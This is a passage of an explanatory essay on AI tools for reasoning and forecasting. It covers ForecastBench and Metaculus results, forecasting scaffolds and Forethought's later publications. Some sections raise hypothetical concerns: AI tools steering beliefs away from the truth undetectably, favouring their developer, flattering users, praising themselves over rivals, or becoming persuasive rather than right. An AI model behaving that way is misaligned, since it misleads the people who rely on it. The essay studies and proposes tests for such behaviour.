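Finnveden also wants teams inside AI companies to work on forecasting or similarly ambitious tools. Their colleagues are among the people he most wants to help, and these teams could continue the work if outside groups fell too far behind. He would like the tools to help governments too, but suspects it is better to improve them elsewhere first. By July 2026 both xAI and Google DeepMind had entered forecasting systems in ForecastBench. So some AI companies are working on forecasting, though we can't tell from this whether they consult the forecasts before making important decisions.

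### AI catches up with the superforecasters

ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower scores are better). Bastani and colleagues adjusted these scores for question difficulty because people and models had answered different questions. Extending the trend in a straight line, they expected AI to catch up in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

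In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, a few months earlier than expected. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, it would still fall at least this far behind them by chance 41% of the time. The figure was about 15% for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, so they could easily be slightly worse than superforecasters.

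According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, by October the best AI scored 68.8 on an index of forecasting accuracy, compared with 68.9 for superforecasters and 62.8 for ordinary people. A perfect score is 100, and always answering 50% earns a 50.

Good Judgment objected that the human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and keep revising their answers, and the company cites research showing that teams do better than individuals. It also suspects that the leading systems may be copying market prices. This has some basis, since GPT-4.5's answers in 2025 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt.

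Good Judgment has a commercial interest here, but the first objection is serious, and the Forecasting Research Institute agrees that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, and Harford reported in October that it was gathering more human forecasts. Copying is a weaker explanation, because 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters in early results from July on the template questions, most of which have no market price to copy. But those questions suit AI, because looking up a lot of data helps in answering them.

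Metaculus runs a comparison that avoids the problem of old human scores. Each season, ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots. The professionals can see and discuss each other's forecasts, which are hidden from the bots. Metaculus compares the professionals' combined forecast with the combined forecast of the ten bots that did best on other questions. On a yes-or-no question that turns out yes, the bots score 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* is the probability they gave and *p* is the professionals'. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did.

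| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Until May 2026, every comparison Metaculus had published put the professionals ahead, usually by a lot. The spring results came out in September. In December, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a lead so small that it is almost no evidence of who is better (p = 0.935). In the individual rankings, professionals still took the top four places, but they held six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

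Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament for humans and AIs. Humans came first and second in spring 2026, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. By 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, according to de Neufville, who works with Preseen. He calls these "more like exhibition results", and luck matters a lot with about fifty questions a season. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

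AI could catch up with human forecasters without going far beyond them. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, the AI researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, because so much of what happens is random. The results so far fit that prediction, but they also fit the view that AI will keep improving past the human level.

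### What a nine-month lead is worth

Most of the best forecasting bots are scaffolds, software that gives an ordinary model tools, searches and a sequence of steps. Metaculus has estimated that a good scaffold improves forecasts as much as about nine months of progress in the underlying models. In autumn 2025, the top five scaffolds had leads of 5 to 11 points a question. Models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so those leads equaled roughly six months to a year of progress. Some people in the field told Astral Codex Ten that nine months was too low. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), Alexander estimated that ordinary models were about six months behind.

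The best of Metaculus's own simple bots fell from 2nd of 96 in mid-2025 to 18th of 173 in spring 2026, which Metaculus attributes to better scaffolds on other bots. But part of the gap probably comes from the models, because the spring bot used GPT-5.1, while nine of the top ten outside bot makers who answered a survey used the newer GPT-5.4. It is therefore unclear from the spring results whether the advantage from scaffolds is growing.

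Either way, this is the kind of short-lived improvement that Finnveden warned about. Ordinary models will probably match an excellent scaffold within about nine months, and sooner if progress speeds up, so building one is a poor way to improve the AI of several years from now. But anyone who keeps rebuilding the scaffold around the newest model can stay ahead, and a nine-month lead could matter a lot while governments are making decisions about transformative AI.

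Finnveden's second rule is now a stronger argument against this work. Several startups sell AI forecasts, and one founder told Alexander that his company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Seven of the ten best bot makers in Metaculus's spring tournament were hobbyists. People will keep improving forecasts of events that are easy to bet on, whether or not anyone funds that work for the benefit of society. The case for outside funding is stronger for questions that will be answered late or never.

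### The questions he cared about most

Finnveden's example of an especially important question is what a US deal with China on AI would lead to. Answering it requires a conditional forecast, an estimate of how likely one event is if another happens first. About a year before Alexander's November essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters and expected gradual improvement. They hoped to have a better measure within a few months.

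Even an accurate conditional forecast can be a bad guide to what to do. Suppose countries are more likely to sign an AI treaty when AI looks dangerous, and the danger is equally likely to be high or low. In this invented example, when the danger is high, countries sign 60% of the time and the chance of a serious accident is 50%. When it is low, they sign 20% of the time and the chance is 10%. The treaty itself doesn't affect the chance of an accident. An accident will still follow 40% of signed treaties but only 23% of refusals, so a politician who looked only at those forecasts might conclude that the treaty causes accidents.

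Asking separately about high and low danger fixes the problem in this example, because at each level the chance of an accident is the same with or without a treaty. Real decisions involve many more factors. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to ask people about but feasible with AI. The forecaster still has to know which factors matter, and nobody can rerun history to check. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing AIs on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

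Long-range forecasts are also hard to check. The question about colds won't be settled until 2040. FutureSearch's AI estimated 7%, Preseen's estimated 8.8% and a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three may have relied on similar evidence and made the same mistake.

Forecasts of AI itself have a worse record. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Alexander writes that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year (there are seven, all famous problems in mathematics). AI has since solved one. Good forecasters should be wrong about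 one in twenty such predictions, but the misses on AI have mostly been underestimates.

These forecasts matter most to Finnveden's argument because he fears that powerful people will underestimate the risk of an AI takeover. A forecaster that predicts elections very well but underestimates the pace of AI progress could make that mistake worse, because its accuracy on elections would give people good reason to trust it.

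Alexander also asked the AI forecasters about a treaty between the US and China to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. He supports such a treaty, and decided that the AIs were probably not good at this kind of question. He noticed that he had rejected their advice the first time it really challenged his views, as Finnveden expected people to do once they knew what an AI had concluded. The record on AI forecasts does give him a fairly good reason to doubt them in this case.

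## How does Forethought's later work relate to the post?

Finnveden's post drew little public discussion. By May 2025 it had 48 points and no comments on LessWrong, and 66 points and one comment on the EA Forum. It got more attention at Forethought, which hosts it and lists Finnveden as an affiliate. Three later Forethought pieces cite the post or thank him, he co-wrote a fourth, and a fifth discusses many of the same topics without naming him.

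People at Forethought knew the post and talked to Finnveden. It is less clear that the post changed their minds, because the same few people comment on one another's drafts, and they could have picked up these ideas in conversation or from Shulman.

### Can the problem wait for superintelligence?

The first of the five pieces, MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, came out on 11 March 2025. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, but that human institutions wouldn't speed up to match. At ten times the speed, they calculate, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. They count AI's effect on society's reasoning among the "grand challenges" of such a period, and link to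 both of Finnveden's 2024 posts where they first mention it.

Some of the dangers they describe are also in Finnveden's January post, such as AI persuasion and the spread of false beliefs that no longer hurt the people who hold them. They add the danger of stubbornness. People who know that AI can argue well for anything may stop listening to any of its arguments, including the correct ones. Institutions might then ignore an AI discovery that should change everyone's plans.

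MacAskill and Moorhouse also answer the objection that there is no need to start early, because humanity has lost anyway if superintelligent AI is misaligned, and an aligned one can repair society's reasoning along with everything else. They reply that AI could start to distort public debate before any AI can help govern the problem, and that some preparations have to happen at human speed. When they wrote, American and British civil servants working on sensitive subjects couldn't easily use the best AI models. Leaders who distrust AI advice may also ignore it even when it is right.

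Forethought also uses the veil of ignorance in its later work, but applies it to power, whereas Finnveden applied it to what AI will conclude. Forethought argues that the US and China could agree now to share the benefits of superintelligence, because each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the benefits to a 20% chance of getting all of them. Once one country has won, it would have no reason to sign such an agreement.

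### Speeding up chosen applications

Three days later, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) published a more practical piece, *AI Tools for Existential Security*. They argue that people worried about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) should speed up the AI applications that would help most. They cite Finnveden's post as further reading on tools for better reasoning, and thank him for comments and conversations.

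Forethought's researchers don't think anyone could bring an important application forward by decades, because companies will build most valuable tools soon after they become possible. Outside effort might bring an obviously profitable product forward by only weeks or months, but tools with less commercial appeal by many months or even years. When AI is improving quickly, that could be enough for a protective technology to arrive before the danger it protects against.

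This makes them more tolerant of short-lived improvements than Finnveden was. They think a scaffold can be worth building even if the next model makes it obsolete, provided it helps at a critical time or helps produce something lasting, such as good training data. They also suggest writing benchmarks, persuading AI companies and governments to spend computing power on these tools, and collecting data, such as examples of identified errors for training AIs that help people avoid big mistakes.

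Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also want AI that helps rivals cooperate, which was missing from Finnveden's answer to the race objection. An AI could negotiate using information that each side wants to keep secret, or serve as an arms inspector that both sides trust not to leak what it sees. Countries that already judge the risk correctly could then make an agreement and check that the others are keeping to it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that the same tools could help a small group take and keep power.

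They roughly estimated that 30% of people in the existential risk field should already be focusing on such work, and that the share could reasonably pass half later. They also pointed out that a single group can speed up a useful tool by itself, whereas delaying a dangerous one often requires wide agreement.

### Five tools for judging what to trust

Forethought published *Design Sketches* on 25 December 2025. It describes five tools for helping people work out what to trust. Forethought thanks Finnveden, among many others, for input. The last column of the table gives the idea in his 2024 post that is closest to each tool, though similarity alone doesn't show that the tool came from the post.

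| Tool | What it would do | Closest idea in the 2024 post |
|---|---|---|
| Community notes for everything | Show brief context beside misleading claims anywhere on the internet | None |
| Rhetoric highlighting | Flag loaded language, weak arguments and misused citations as people read or write | Learning which arguments mislead people |
| Reliability tracking | Rate public figures on their past claims, predictions and promises | Track records, but for AIs |
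| Epistemic virtue evals | Test AIs for bias, flattery and manipulation, and publish rankings | Independent reports on AIs' truthfulness |
| Provenance tracing | Trace a claim back through citations to the original data | Openness about how AIs reach results |

The tests of AIs add the most detail to the social measures that Finnveden only listed. Forethought suggests a "flip test" to catch an AI that favours its developer. The test gives the AI the same scenario twice, with the names of the organisations swapped. If the AI prefers whichever plan has its developer's name on it, it is biased. Another test would extract every claim that a careful reader could attribute to the AI, check each against sources, and penalise wording that someone could read as false. None of the five tools would do the job of the government agency or the laws that Finnveden proposed.

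Reliability tracking shows how much judgement such a tool needs. The software would work in four steps:

1. It collects a person's public statements.
2. It takes a sample of specific claims, dates them, and sorts them into factual claims, predictions and promises.
3. It checks factual claims against primary sources, predictions against what happened, and promises against what the person did and when.
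4. It combines the results into a rating for each type of claim, which users can open to see the method and the individual judgements.

A company head might be rated as reliable about products already on sale but very unreliable about release dates. Vague statements are harder to rate. Forethought's best guess is to average over the plausible meanings, so a prediction that proved true on a reading with 60% of the weight and false on the rest would score 0.6. People could also protect their rating by saying only dull things or deleting old mistakes, so the tool would have to track who makes interesting claims and who deletes past ones. It would also have to withstand lawsuits, and attacks from people it rates badly.

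Cost is less of an obstacle for tools with a large audience. At late-2025 prices, Forethought estimated that an AI-written note on a tweet would cost 1 to 10 cents, and compiling a person's track record would cost from cents to hundreds of dollars. Rhetoric highlighting was more expensive, at a minimum of $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars per hour of reading. This assumes that a person reads about 600 sentences an hour and that each sentence takes five AI calls of 1,000 tokens (word fragments), for a total of 3 million tokens.

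Forethought expects that most people won't seek these tools out, so it suggests building them into browsers and social media or selling them to experts such as journalists. The social network X already has community notes, which appear only if readers from across the political spectrum find them helpful. Forethought would have AI predict which notes will pass, so that they appear sooner. Requiring approval from across the spectrum makes it hard for one side to control which notes appear, but it also blocks true notes that one side strongly dislikes.

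Forethought's greatest hope is that people would lie less if lying made them look bad. It contrasts a high-honesty equilibrium, where lies are rare and people investigate them, with a low-honesty one, where everybody lies and faces little punishment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a politician gains 1 point from a lie that goes unnoticed and loses 5 if someone exposes it. Lying is the better policy only while the chance of exposure is below 17%, so a tool that raised it from 10% to 30% would make honesty the better policy. If voters hardly care and the politician loses only half a point when exposed, lying remains the better policy until the chance reaches 67%, so the same tool would not give the politician a reason to be honest.

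### When AI builds the tools

Finnveden returned to the subject in *AI for AI for Epistemics*, which he wrote with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Forethought published in April 2026. They ask what happens to AI for epistemics once AI does much of the research and development.

Forethought writes that in 2024 the main obstacle to these tools was the quality of the underlying models. By 2026 the obstacle was more often that nobody had put in the work, and Forethought was fairly confident that several applications could already be very useful if somebody built them. As AI takes over design, programming and experiments, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. Progress will then depend more on who has that computing power, whether people trust and use the right tools, and whether developers can tell a good answer from a bad one.

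In forecasting results published since then, AI has roughly caught up with superforecasters, which fits this account well. Dai's complaints about AI's judgement fit it less well, because the models themselves still seem to be a large part of the problem where feedback is poor.

When there is no ground truth, developers can ask people to judge the answers, but Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden expect this to become relatively more expensive. Suppose a tool costs $1 million to build, including $100,000 for human judges. If AI makes everything else a hundred times cheaper, the other costs fall to $9,000 and the judges account for 92% of the total. Developers will then be tempted to use AI judges, whose small errors could shrink or grow as each system helps to train the next. An error that shrinks by 10% each round falls to about an eighth of its original size after 20 rounds, while one that grows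 by 10% each round becomes almost seven times as large.

That is one way to get what they call epistemic misalignment, in which powerful tools steer people's beliefs away from the truth and nobody can detect it. The tools could do this without seeking power or intending to deceive anyone, if they were very good at something that resembles finding the truth, such as giving explanations people find satisfying. In an extreme case, people might hand the future over to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreat conscious ones.

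Their other main worry is trust lock-in. People use tools they trust and come to trust tools that many others use, so an early tool can be hard to displace even when a better one exists. Someone with an agenda could exploit this with a supposedly neutral assistant. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden think a mediocre product is perhaps more likely to become established first, and to praise itself and disparage its rivals because of commercial incentives.

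They suggest several ways to prepare:

- Persuade AI companies, large funders and governments that these tools deserve computing power, and help them choose which to build.
- Start collecting data that takes human time to produce, such as examples of wise decisions or recordings of researchers' discussions.
- Design ways for AIs to train against themselves that should bring them closer to the truth as computing power grows.
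- Study how current tools fail, and what good calibration would even mean where there is no ground truth.
- Make tools open to inspection, so that people can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust.

They would also like organisations that serve the public to build the tools, but few of those can afford it. As a compromise, they suggest that poorer organisations with good incentives evaluate the tools that richer ones make. This is similar to the idea of independent evaluators in Finnveden's 2024 post.

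They apply all this to three cases. Forecasting worries them least, except at very long range, because outcomes provide ground truth, a good record attracts users, and investors are probably interested already. They think the most useful contribution may be data infrastructure, for example to support models without recent knowledge, which Finnveden wanted for past-casting. A forecaster that everyone trusted could change the outcome, as when a prediction that a bank will fail starts a run on it, but they expect there will be plenty of time to prepare for that.

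For tools that track misinformation, the main danger is trust lock-in. Building a good one currently takes editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible groups tend to have more of. Once computing power can replace much of that judgement and expertise, less responsible groups can compete more easily, so Forethought sees more urgency in getting good tools into use.

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden most fear epistemic misalignment in conceptual research, such as philosophy. People are poor judges of whether an idea has clarified something or only feels as if it has, and an AI trained on their reactions could learn to be persuasive instead of right. The two mention Dai's concern about this and agree that it is crucial. They propose research into self-training methods that there is some reason to think would lead towards the truth, but this is still a long way from a solution.

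The later work keeps much of the 2024 programme. Finnveden still wants AI companies and governments to take an interest early and still prefers methods that improve with more computing power. The biggest changes are that the plan now centres on trust and ground truth, which he had already expected to matter, and that he sees the tools themselves as a possible source of harm. In January 2024 he mentioned the advantage of filling a niche first as a reason to start early, and two years later it is also one of his two main worries.

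### Loops that reinforce or correct themselves

Also in April 2026, Forethought published *AI impacts on epistemics*, in which Rose Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt ask whether AI will make it easier or harder to understand the world. They don't name Finnveden, but they share his hope of avoiding "unforced errors" and his interest in feedback loops.

They think it could go well or badly, because good and bad reasoning both tend to reinforce themselves. Their example of good reasoning reinforcing itself is the Scientific Revolution, and their example for bad reasoning is cults that cut members off from sceptical relatives. Besides the familiar loop in which developers train models on AI-written text, they describe a market loop in which the behaviour of early AIs shapes what customers expect and will pay for.

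Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt go further than Finnveden by identifying two things that have stopped such loops in the past. First, distorting the truth takes effort, because a government needs willing helpers and provokes more opposition the more it distorts. AI can replace the helpers. Second, people who keep being deceived eventually stop believing the source and find other ways to check. People adapt at human speed, though, and AI may change things faster.

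Both points make a runaway loop more plausible, but we can still only guess how far one could go. The historical examples don't show how far a whole society could go, because a cult is small and surrounded by people who disagree with it. Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt call it "decently likely" that reasoning will become much better or much worse than it has ever been. They suspect that adaptation may fail more completely when reasoning is getting worse than when it is improving. If politicians respond to rhetoric highlighting with subtler language, readers are still better off than before, but institutions may react too slowly when their staff drift into separate AI-filtered bubbles.

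A reader's comment under the essay suggests that most of the work may be in getting people to want accurate beliefs at all. People who feel threatened often say and believe whatever strengthens their own group. Flooding the public with falsehoods encourages this even if nobody believes them, because people correctly conclude that it's hard to tell what is true and give up trying. In the earlier example of the politician, a tool that exposes lies would do little good if voters didn't mind being lied to.

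### Does early adoption prevent lock-in or cause it?

Where adoption is the main obstacle, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden recommend getting some tools into use before they are very good. They admit that this could conflict with avoiding trust lock-in. They answer that some tool will get the first-mover advantage anyway, so developing tools earlier doesn't clearly make a bad outcome more likely. If people who worry about lock-in hold back, they might even do harm by leaving the field to those who don't.

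This is a good answer when the alternative is a careless or dishonest competitor. It is less convincing when the alternative is a better tool a year or two later, because the early tool may then be the mediocre one that people get stuck with. That risk depends on how easily users can tell that a better tool has arrived. Users of a forecasting tool can see its mistakes in its record, which gives them a reason to switch. A philosophical adviser's mistakes may never show up, and Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden themselves worry that people will adopt such tools too easily.

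Some of these ideas were already in use when Forethought described them. Bots had begun writing notes on X in 2025, under the same approval process as human authors, and early prototypes of reliability trackers existed. In its newsletter piece *AI tools for collective epistemics*, Forethought asked readers for ideas on how to build the rest.

Forethought's two newest publications in mid-November 2026 were on other subjects, but one bears on the role of computing power. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, James Tillman argues that some AIs now keep improving when they spend far more computing power on a task than they did in training. He thinks this probably works best where small improvements are easy to recognise, as in mathematics, and that it will spread as AIs get better at noticing subtle differences in quality. If so, a large computing budget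 will help with philosophy later than with mathematics, and Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden's hardest case will remain hard even for the richest developers.
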